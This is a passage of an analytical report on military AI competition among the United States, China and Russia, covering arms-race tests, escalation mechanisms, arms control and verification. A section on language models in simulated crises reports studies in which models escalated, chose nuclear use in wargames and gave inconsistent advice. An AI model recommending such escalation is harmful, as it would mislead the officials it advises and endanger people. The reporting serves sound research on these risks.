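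CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that there are so many measures of an AI race that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". For example, the competition looks steady when measured by total budgets but frantic when measured by the 2027 drone request.

CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) raises the last objection, shared by advocates of restraint, that talk of a race is itself dangerous. Scharre worries that fear of losing a race will lead militaries to skip testing, and his example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers, short of time, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous kind of airflow that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival. Hegseth's cuts to weapons testing fit Scharre's prediction quite well, but Hegseth also dislikes slow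 procurement regardless of any race, so fear of losing one probably explains only part of the cuts.

By the three tests, the United States and China are clearly rivals, and each has reacted to the other to some extent. By 2026 their overall spending was not growing fast enough to count as an arms race. Spending in some areas was, such as Chinese satellites, and spending on American drones will be too if Congress approves it. "AI arms race" is still a misleading name, but an arms race in uncrewed weapons may well be starting. That would be hard to deny if Congress approved most of the drone money and China then ordered drones at a similar pace. If the American increase lasts only one year, or China keeps to its usual rate of growth, Scharre's view that this is not an arms race will hold for longer than the 2027 request suggests.

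### Russia's separate race

Russia's military spending has grown easily fast enough to meet the speed test, but it jumped because Russia invaded Ukraine, not because of AI or the United States. Russia publishes no useful total for military AI, and much of its military budget is secret. SIPRI estimated its total military spending in 2024 at less than a sixth of the American figure, so Wallace would probably not have counted the two countries as comparable, except in nuclear weapons. Russia also lacks the chips and models to compete with the United States in large AI systems, which the United States is building mainly because of China.

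Russia is racing mainly against Ukraine. Each names the other as its enemy, both produce drones in enormous numbers, and each counters the other's jamming or guidance within weeks or months. By Ukraine's count, which Ferguson cites, its drones hit nearly 180,000 Russian targets in May 2026, 12 per cent more than in April. Many scholars reserve the term "arms race" for peacetime and would call this a war. But it closely matches the biological sense of the term, which Scharre also discusses, in which predators evolve better claws, their prey evolve better armour, and neither keeps an advantage for long.

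Cost is starting to matter in the way Richardson's model predicts. After several years of steep increases, Russia's adopted budget for 2026 set aside slightly less for defence than the year before, although the war continued.

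## Whether military AI makes war more likely

Rivals can arm against each other for decades without fighting, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Military AI could still make war more likely, either by giving a leader a better reason to attack or by causing inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows in a way that neither side intended. Analysts describe four main mechanisms, all of which operate in a crisis that already exists, such as a standoff near Taiwan.

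### A fragile network rewards the first strike

As AI makes a battle network faster, a military relies on the network more and loses more if it fails. Its opponent therefore gains more by attacking the network first. Each side knows the other has this incentive, so either may attack because it expects to be attacked.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a leader values a peaceful end to the crisis at 100, a war in which the leader's own side strikes first at 40, and one in which the enemy strikes first at 10. If the leader believes the enemy will strike with probability *p*, waiting has an expected value of 100 − 90*p*, so striking first is better once *p* is above two-thirds. If the networks become more powerful and more fragile, striking first might be worth 60 and being struck first 0. The threshold then falls to 40 per cent, even though the leader still values peace most.

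The best evidence for this mechanism is that the Chinese and American militaries both favour attacking the enemy's network early. The PLA advocates this in its textbooks, and American forces did it in Venezuela and Iran.

The best counterargument is that states have rarely gone to war because they feared an imminent attack. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three such wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. Leaders usually hesitate to fire first, because they would take the blame and might still avoid the war by waiting. They would also have to expect retaliation from a nuclear power, however well the first strike went.

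AI can also make a network less fragile. An enemy gains less from jamming a drone that can work without its radio link, or a kill web that has backups for every link. But the American military already relies on Maven for almost all its targeting in a major campaign, while kill webs exist mostly in articles and simulations. For now, dependence on these networks is probably growing faster than their resilience.

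### Machines that react before leaders can

In Altmann and Sauer's worst case, two swarms start fighting over a misread glint of sunlight. The same could happen between missile defences that fire without human approval. Leaders might have settled the incident by telephone, but they would learn of it only after the fighting had started. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the common term for this, "flash wars". CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control. CNAS adds that such a war might also be hard to end.

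Automated defences have misidentified aircraft in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, after software classified both planes as enemy missiles. The crews had very little time to question the classification. Neither incident led to retaliation, because the aircraft and the batteries were on the same side.

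RAND explored what might happen between enemies in a wargame, published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The players represented China, the United States and American allies in a future where all of them had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, gives a move-by-move account:

1. An American cyber attack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI command system. It had little effect, because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the system.
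2. Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China blockaded a single Japanese port with a single destroyer. The Americans saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
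5. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired a huge missile salvo at their fleets, which withdrew.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the Japanese account, though, misunderstanding seems to have mattered more than speed. Nobody could tell what the AI's blockade meant, and China apparently thought it could destroy uncrewed machines at little risk. The automatic missile defences provoked nothing, although they sound like the most dangerous step.

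RAND also found that escalation was less likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, as on the American side in the game. The Chinese side reversed these roles, which let it choose when to escalate, so the safer arrangement had a military disadvantage. These findings all come from one exploratory game, and other players might have behaved differently.

Real incidents with uncrewed aircraft have ended more calmly. When Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit an American drone over the Black Sea, and the United States protested but did not retaliate. After a fight at machine speed, leaders would still have to decide whether to continue.

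But these leaders had hours or days to decide. Kempkey and colleagues give long decision times as one reason the proxy wars of the Cold War never became a war between the superpowers. Leaders would have much less time if hundreds of missiles were already in the air from the first exchange.

### False data and false alarms

Software can combine true reports with tracks that a hacker has altered and false echoes from a jammer, and present them all as a single clear picture. A commander who trusts the picture and has little time may order an attack on an enemy who has done nothing.

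On 9 November 1979, a training scenario accidentally got into the live computers of the American missile-warning system, and the displays showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. The check worked because the stations did not depend on the affected computers. A network that merges all its data before anyone sees it could remove that safeguard.

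Even a very good warning system produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose an attack comes on one day in 100,000, and the system catches 99 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, it will detect roughly one attack and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms will be real.

A second system with the same error rates would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first system's. Both would then raise a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, so an alarm from both would be about 91 per cent likely to be real. But if both relied on the same hacked satellite, the second alarm would add almost no evidence.

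The answer also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm:

| Situation | Chance of an attack that day | Chance of a false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Ordinary times, better software | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| Severe crisis with heavy jamming | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 9% |

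Officers are right to take an alarm much more seriously in a crisis, but an enemy is also most likely to jam and deceive during one. Officers who did not realise how much this had raised the false-alarm rate would think an alarm was 91 per cent likely to be real when the true figure was 9 per cent.

The best reply is that trained people don't automatically trust their machines. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. Kahn (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, reports an experiment in which people identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Cadets at West Point, the American military academy, were better than the general public at judging when to trust the algorithm.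 That is encouraging, but the cadets were not in combat. A skilled deceiver would also design a false attack to convince officers like Petrov.

### When conventional and nuclear forces share a network

Specialists use the word "entanglement" for conventional and nuclear forces that depend on the same equipment. Suppose China blinds the American satellites that warn of both conventional and nuclear missile attacks, so that its conventional missiles can hit airbases by surprise. American leaders could not be sure what China intended, and might put their nuclear forces on alert. China would see the alert and fear a nuclear strike in turn.

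The joint American network may increase this overlap between conventional and nuclear systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that one of the five lines of effort in the Pentagon's strategy is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Escalation Workshop* cites reports that two American missile-tracking radars in Japan also supply data for defending the American homeland. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an American attack on its launchers might destroy part of China's nuclear force by mistake.

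AI software that finds mobile missile launchers for a conventional strike could also find the launchers that guarantee nuclear retaliation. A state that feared losing its nuclear launchers might disperse them early or consider using them. A RAND paper summarised in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) describes AI-controlled doomsday machines as unlikely. It gives more weight to the danger that AI could encourage people to take terrible risks.

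The war in Ukraine provides the strongest evidence against expecting nuclear escalation. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and in June 2025 they destroyed bombers that Russia used for conventional missile attacks but that were also part of its nuclear forces. Russia's published policy had said since 2020 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on sites needed for nuclear retaliation, but Russia did not use them. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could not have mistaken these attacks for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. It might well react differently if American missiles hit the same radar.

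### Language models in simulated crises

Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons, but a staff officer could still ask a language model for options in a crisis. Researchers have therefore tested what models recommend.

The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had each of five models play eight invented countries for 14 days, ten times from each of three starting points. The countries chose among 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. No model de-escalated significantly over the 14 days, and all of them built up their armed forces. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26 even when the game began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent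 of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario and none of GPT-4's, but 7 per cent of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without safety training. These models are now obsolete, and the researchers had given some of the countries conflicting goals.

The results also depend on how people set up the models. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Making its answers less random reduced average escalation by 48 per cent, and telling it to consider de-escalation reduced it by 57 per cent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models were premature. Their findings may not apply to larger models, and a staff that wanted aggressive options could presumably write instructions that increase escalation.

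Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared three GPT models with 214 security experts in 48 teams. In their scenario, an American carrier group faces Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and a new AI weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the more capable GPT-4 did so for only 10 and GPT-4o for only 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting, although all three models were also more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon. The models behaved much the same when told that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", which makes them a poor guide to what Xi or Putin would do.

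*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), a model used battlefield nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against other models but won 75 per cent of those with a time limit, often by escalating sharply near the end.

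Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose something slightly less extreme, but a rule that randomly made some moves more violent turned its choice into all-out nuclear war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* argues that these two outcomes reveal more about the rule than about GPT-5.2. The podcast Harvest of Mars adds that in one scenario the models were told they would certainly be destroyed if they did not strike first.

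A bigger problem is that Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a model that used nuclear weapons was often playing well. The effect of deadlines is more worrying, because it suggests that a model which seems cautious in one test may not be cautious in another. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

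*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios, half of them on escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, but to make nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

Part of the difference arises because Payne counted games instead of individual answers. His games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). That is half of Payne's figure, and his rules and deadlines probably explain much of the remaining difference.

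Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were unreliable advisers. They asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, but only about 10 per cent when advising the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a strike much less often in Japanese than in English. Most of these experiments used English, but a PLA officer would presumably write in Chinese.

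### What no simulation can show

Researchers can use simulations to find ways a crisis might go wrong, but not to estimate how often it would. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because they have records of many fires. There has been no war between major powers with AI on both sides, so researchers have no real case to check the simulations against.

The experts and models playing these games also face no real consequences, whereas a president might lose a city. That danger could make real leaders more careful or make them panic.

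Researchers also cannot include the enemy's real software in their studies. A flash war would depend on how secret Chinese and American programs reacted to each other, and those programs might interact for the first time during the crisis. Even the language models in these studies lacked the instructions, documents and tools that a military would add.

### How AI could calm a crisis

James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, argued in 2020 that AI decision support would be "fundamentally destabilizing" because it would replace human empathy and intuition. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), of the American weapons laboratory Sandia, instead thought AI could strengthen deterrence in space by assessing threats faster and informing leaders better.

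The Cuban missile crisis supports the view that military AI could make war less likely. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba before most of them were ready, which gave President Kennedy almost a week to consider a response in private. Software that had found the missiles a month earlier would have given him even more time.

Better information does not always reveal an opponent's intentions. The US Department of Defense's *Regional Net Assessment Amphibious Warfare Simulation* (2014) describes a simulated war between the United States and China in which the Chinese side moved nuclear missiles out of their bases to keep them safe. The Americans took this as a show of resolve and sent their missile submarines to sea. Later the Chinese moved submarines as a deliberate signal, but the Americans never learned of it. Better sensors and software might have detected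 the submarines, but they would not have revealed why the missiles had moved.

AI could also strengthen defence. If it helps Taiwan and the United States find and sink an invasion fleet, Beijing has less reason to send one. But a defence deters only if the attacker knows about it, and, as Work pointed out, satellites cannot count AI as they once counted Soviet forces. Demonstrating the software would help China defeat it, so both sides might go on believing they would win.

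It is less clear that a shrinking American lead makes war more likely, as Robert Work and his allies fear. The United States attacked Venezuela and Iran in 2026, when its lead over both was enormous. Russia probably invaded Ukraine in 2022 because its leaders overestimated their forces, whose network did not work well. These wars are weak evidence of how China and the United States would treat each other, because none of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons, but they suggest that overconfidence can be as dangerous as parity.

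Military AI probably makes a serious crisis between the United States and China more likely to turn into a war, though nobody can say by how much. Entanglement and false data are the most worrying mechanisms, because they could mislead even careful leaders who had time to think. Either country could reduce both dangers without waiting for the other by keeping some of its nuclear warning sensors separate from the network it uses for conventional war.

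## Whether limits can be agreed and checked

A government can separate its own warning sensors without other countries' agreement. Most other limits on military AI are worth less unless rivals also accept them, and the record so far is discouraging. On 6 November 2025, the United States and Russia voted against three United Nations resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI. Votes are only a rough guide to which limits governments will accept, since governments sometimes oppose a resolution whose terms they already follow or support one that would not constrain them.

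### Positions and votes

The United States has fairly detailed rules for itself but resists binding international ones. Qi explains that a Pentagon directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Abroad, Washington has promoted a voluntary declaration on responsible military AI, which neither China nor Russia has endorsed.

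China calls for rules under the United Nations, but the ban it has proposed is very narrow. In papers for UN talks in 2018 and 2022, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal ones that work without any human control, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways their makers did not expect. A weapon that lacked any one of these features, such as one that could be switched off, would apparently be acceptable. Hardly any commander would want a weapon with all of them, so the PLA could accept this ban without giving up much.

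Russia argues that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. In a 2024 working paper, it added that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against states' defence interests, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The three votes of November 2025 took place in the General Assembly's disarmament committee:

- **Autonomous weapons.** The committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to urge states to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports. The United States and Russia voted against and China abstained, according to Vision of Humanity. The full assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.
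- **Military AI in general.** A resolution to study the risks and hold a three-day meeting about them passed by 166 to 5. Burundi, Israel and North Korea joined the United States and Russia in opposing it, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.
- **AI in nuclear command.** A resolution calling on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia again voted against.

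The United States had supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024, but its delegation now objected that the text might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

The American vote on nuclear weapons is odd because the United States had already accepted the main demand. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had said the same in 2022, but China had not previously joined such a statement. The vote probably reflects the Trump administration's dislike of UN rules more than any wish to automate a nuclear launch.

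Russia does not appear to have made a comparable commitment. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on a launch order if a nuclear strike had killed the country's leaders. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. By most accounts, officers in a bunker would have to send the order, so the system is only partly automatic.

Voluntary principles have not done much better than UN resolutions. In February 2026, 85 countries attended the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 endorsed its twenty principles, which included thorough testing and human responsibility for AI weapons. The United States and China both declined. The American refusal is hard to reconcile with the argument that voluntary principles are better than a treaty.

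### What Geneva left undecided

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

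A review conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Delegates negotiated informally to get round the Russian veto and announced a deal at 4:30 in the morning on 21 November.

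Under the deal, government experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but the parties did not decide whether it would be binding. France wanted some parts to be binding and others not, while Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel joined the United States in resisting binding rules, according to two EU diplomats. The experts' text will need consensus, so the United States or Russia can still block it.

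The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. The Red Cross has the better case if the aim is to bind the great powers soon, but the result included an agreed definition and a drafting schedule, which is more than the previous decade of talks had produced.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

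The United States and China made more progress with each other in 2026, though little of it concerned weapons. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese government confirmed plans for official talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Such a protocol would restrict criminals and terrorists rather than either country's armed forces.

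China and the United States held the first round of their AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

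Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said they had nevertheless agreed on human involvement in military AI.

*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Bessent describing this agreement in two ways. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would rule out the automatic mode of the American navy's Aegis air-defence system, which the second would allow. The second would also allow drones that choose their own targets once a general has approved the operation, and it is much more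 plausible. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

### Why missiles are easier to limit

Cold War arms control depended on objects that outsiders could count or measure. Satellites could photograph missile silos, which took a long time to build. Inspectors could use instruments for harder cases. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, as Fujimoto and Benz describe.

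A drone that waits for a pilot's approval can be physically identical to one that does not. Suppose a treaty bans the second kind, and a country secretly puts the banned software on 100 of its 10,000 drones. Inspectors who test 300 drones at random have a 95 per cent chance of testing at least one of the 100 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). That method would work well for a banned warhead, but the country can load legal software when the inspectors arrive and restore the banned version after they leave, which reduces the chance of detection to close to zero.

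Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and use it to check the drones they were allowed to see. The fingerprint would not show how the program behaves in an unfamiliar situation, and researchers cannot yet interpret neural networks well enough to determine this.

Limits on military AI are harder to check because companies and armies use much the same software. Inspectors would need access to firms that have nothing to do with the military, or they would miss much of what the military could use. Very large data centres are easier to find, so a limit on training the biggest models might be possible to check. But such a limit would do little about drones that run on a small computer sold to hobbyists.

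A thorough inspection could also show inspectors how to defeat the weapon. Counting missiles reveals little about how to stop them, but an inspector who can test a ship-recognition program on enough pictures will learn which disguises fool it. Even a government that obeys the rules therefore has a good reason to keep inspectors out.

Negotiations can also be too slow to keep up with the technology. The first Soviet-American talks on limiting nuclear weapons took two and a half years, and AI can change radically in that time. Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for AI arms control in the usual sense. They recommend starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed ceilings. The political climate is bad even for limiting weapons that are easy to count. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads,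 expired in February 2026.

### Human control of nuclear launch

A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launch is almost impossible to check, because no government will let foreigners examine its nuclear command system. This may not matter much, because leaders have little wish to hand their most important decision to a machine, and a secret automatic launcher would not deter adversaries who didn't know about it.

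A government might still want automatic retaliation if it feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders. Russia has prepared for that possibility with Perimeter, and would probably give up more than the United States by making the promise. That may be why it has stayed silent, though it could also be holding out for something in return.

The promise of human control is weakest on the steps before the decision. Qi points out that AI is spreading into many parts of the command system, so the problem extends beyond who can order a launch. A president with six minutes to act on a false warning from software would still count as a human in control. A more useful agreement would also cover the warning, for example by requiring confirmation from a second sensor that does not share the first one's data. Outsiders could not check that either, but each side would have its own reasons to comply.

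### Autonomous attacks on people

Many governments and campaigners want to ban weapons that select and attack people without human approval. Such a ban could still allow autonomous attacks on ships, tanks and radars. Taiwan could then send autonomous drones against landing ships, and China could use them against radars and missile launchers. Russia and Ukraine would lose more, because both use drones to hunt infantry under heavy jamming.

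Evidence of violations would come mostly from battlefields. Investigators can recover a drone's camera, computer and perhaps its software. It is harder to prove that no pilot chose the target, which is also the main uncertainty about Russia's V2U. Armies could keep sealed records of who approved each attack and open them after a disputed strike. But the Pentagon has not published its investigation of the school strike in Minab, so it would probably be reluctant to give such records to foreigners.

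States that favour a ban on autonomous attacks could agree on one without the United States, China and Russia, as they did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Those three never joined the landmine treaty, but many other countries destroyed their stocks. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear Russia. States would face the same pressure to leave a ban on autonomous attacks wherever jamming made human control difficult.

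### Restraint toward nuclear command networks

Governments could promise not to hack, jam or destroy the networks that control nuclear weapons and warn of nuclear attack. They have made similar promises before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of signs of interference with their warning systems. In 1972 they promised not to interfere with the satellites they used to check compliance with arms treaties.

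Physical attacks on satellites would be fairly easy to detect, but cyber intrusions would be harder. Because spying on a network looks so much like preparing to attack it, an agreement might have to ban all intrusion into nuclear networks, including espionage, and intelligence agencies would strongly oppose such a ban.

The two sides would also have to specify what is off limits. Many American satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If Washington listed them all as nuclear, Beijing would have to give up some of the most valuable targets in system destruction warfare. Listing only a few would show Beijing which ones mattered most. China would gain some protection for its smaller nuclear force, but the United States would probably gain more in a conventional war, so China is unlikely to accept a long list. It is more likely to accept a short list of satellites used only for nuclear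 warning and command, which would also give the United States a reason to separate its nuclear and conventional networks.

### Hotlines and the 1972 naval agreement

Incident channels and advance notifications are the easiest of these measures to check, since each side knows whether the other has answered a call or announced an exercise. Qi suggests that officials use an AI channel only to establish whether a malfunction was real, local, faked or spreading, not to try to solve a crisis. They would tell each other when the incident happened, which systems it affected, what had been done to contain it and whether there were any signs of deception.

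Suppose a Chinese uncrewed boat rams an American destroyer, and American leaders think an accident and an attack are equally likely. If China would call to report an accident after 90 per cent of real accidents but also after 50 per cent of attacks, a call should raise their estimate of the chance of an accident only to 64 per cent. If China would recall its other boats after 90 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks, a recall should raise the estimate to 90 per cent, even without a call. A communication channel is therefore most useful when the caller can back up the message with something the other side can see.

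The best precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their warships had been harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, to signal their intentions and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. The two navies gave advance warning of dangerous exercises and met every year to go through complaints in private.

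The agreement governed behaviour and did not limit ships or weapons. It worked fairly well because crews on both sides could see and photograph that behaviour, and because neither navy gained much from collisions. Some harassment continued, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

The same approach could avoid much of the difficulty of inspecting software. A rule that an uncrewed boat must stay a certain distance from a foreign warship applies whether a sailor or a program is steering, and a breach is visible either way. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems in 2021. The 1972 text needs updating because it defines aircraft as "manned" and ships as having crews. It therefore did not clearly cover the American drone that a Russian fighter hit over the Black Sea in 2023.

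Working agreements are harder to reach with China than they were with the Soviet Union. In 2014 China agreed with the United States on rules for naval and air encounters, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. Soviet and American ships both sailed the world and wanted the same protection, but Beijing objects to any American patrols near its coast and so may not want to make them safer. China has also suspended military talks to show displeasure, as it did after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan in August 2022.

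China may be more interested in a channel for cyber incidents. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor argues that Beijing fears being exposed to powerful American cyber tools that it cannot obtain. A line for reporting accidents with those tools would help China at least as much as the United States.

### If a rival cheats

Sceptics have good historical reasons to expect cheating. The worst case is the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. More recently, Xi and President Obama agreed in 2015 that neither government would steal business secrets by hacking. Chinese intrusions fell for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The United States also accused Russia of building a missile that the 1987 treaty banned, and left the treaty in 2019. Chinese and Russian sceptics can reply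 that the United States leaves agreements when they become inconvenient, as it did in 2002 with the treaty limiting missile defences.

They also point out that cheating is easier for some governments than others. American auditors, reporters and company employees would have a reasonable chance of exposing a secret programme, while their Chinese and Russian counterparts would risk prison for trying. If nobody can inspect for compliance, a limit could therefore constrain the United States more than its rivals.

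This argument is strong against agreements that become dangerous when only one side obeys, but much weaker against rules that a government would be wise to follow even if its rivals did not.

| Limit | What a secret cheat gains | What the other side loses by complying |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Little, unless it fears losing its leaders | Almost nothing |
| No autonomous attacks on people | Drones that can hunt soldiers despite jamming | Possibly a land battle |
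| Leaving nuclear networks alone | A head start in disabling nuclear forces | Some conventional targets and intelligence |
| Incident rules and hotlines | A short delay or some confusion | Very little |

The United States can keep its nuclear decisions in human hands and its uncrewed boats at a safe distance without having to trust Russia or China. It would give up little by promising these things publicly, and doing so may reassure a rival that really is afraid. But a ban on autonomous attacks on people would require trust, or much better inspection than anyone can now offer, so the great powers are unlikely to obey one in a serious war.

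Sceptics can still argue that an empty promise does harm by making leaders feel safer than they are, and that danger is real if governments treat a statement about human control as sufficient. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered scepticism about official talks on AI appropriate, but still thought Trump was right to raise the subject with Xi. An incident channel is easier to judge than a statement, because the two militaries can run drills on it, including at night, and check whether someone answers.
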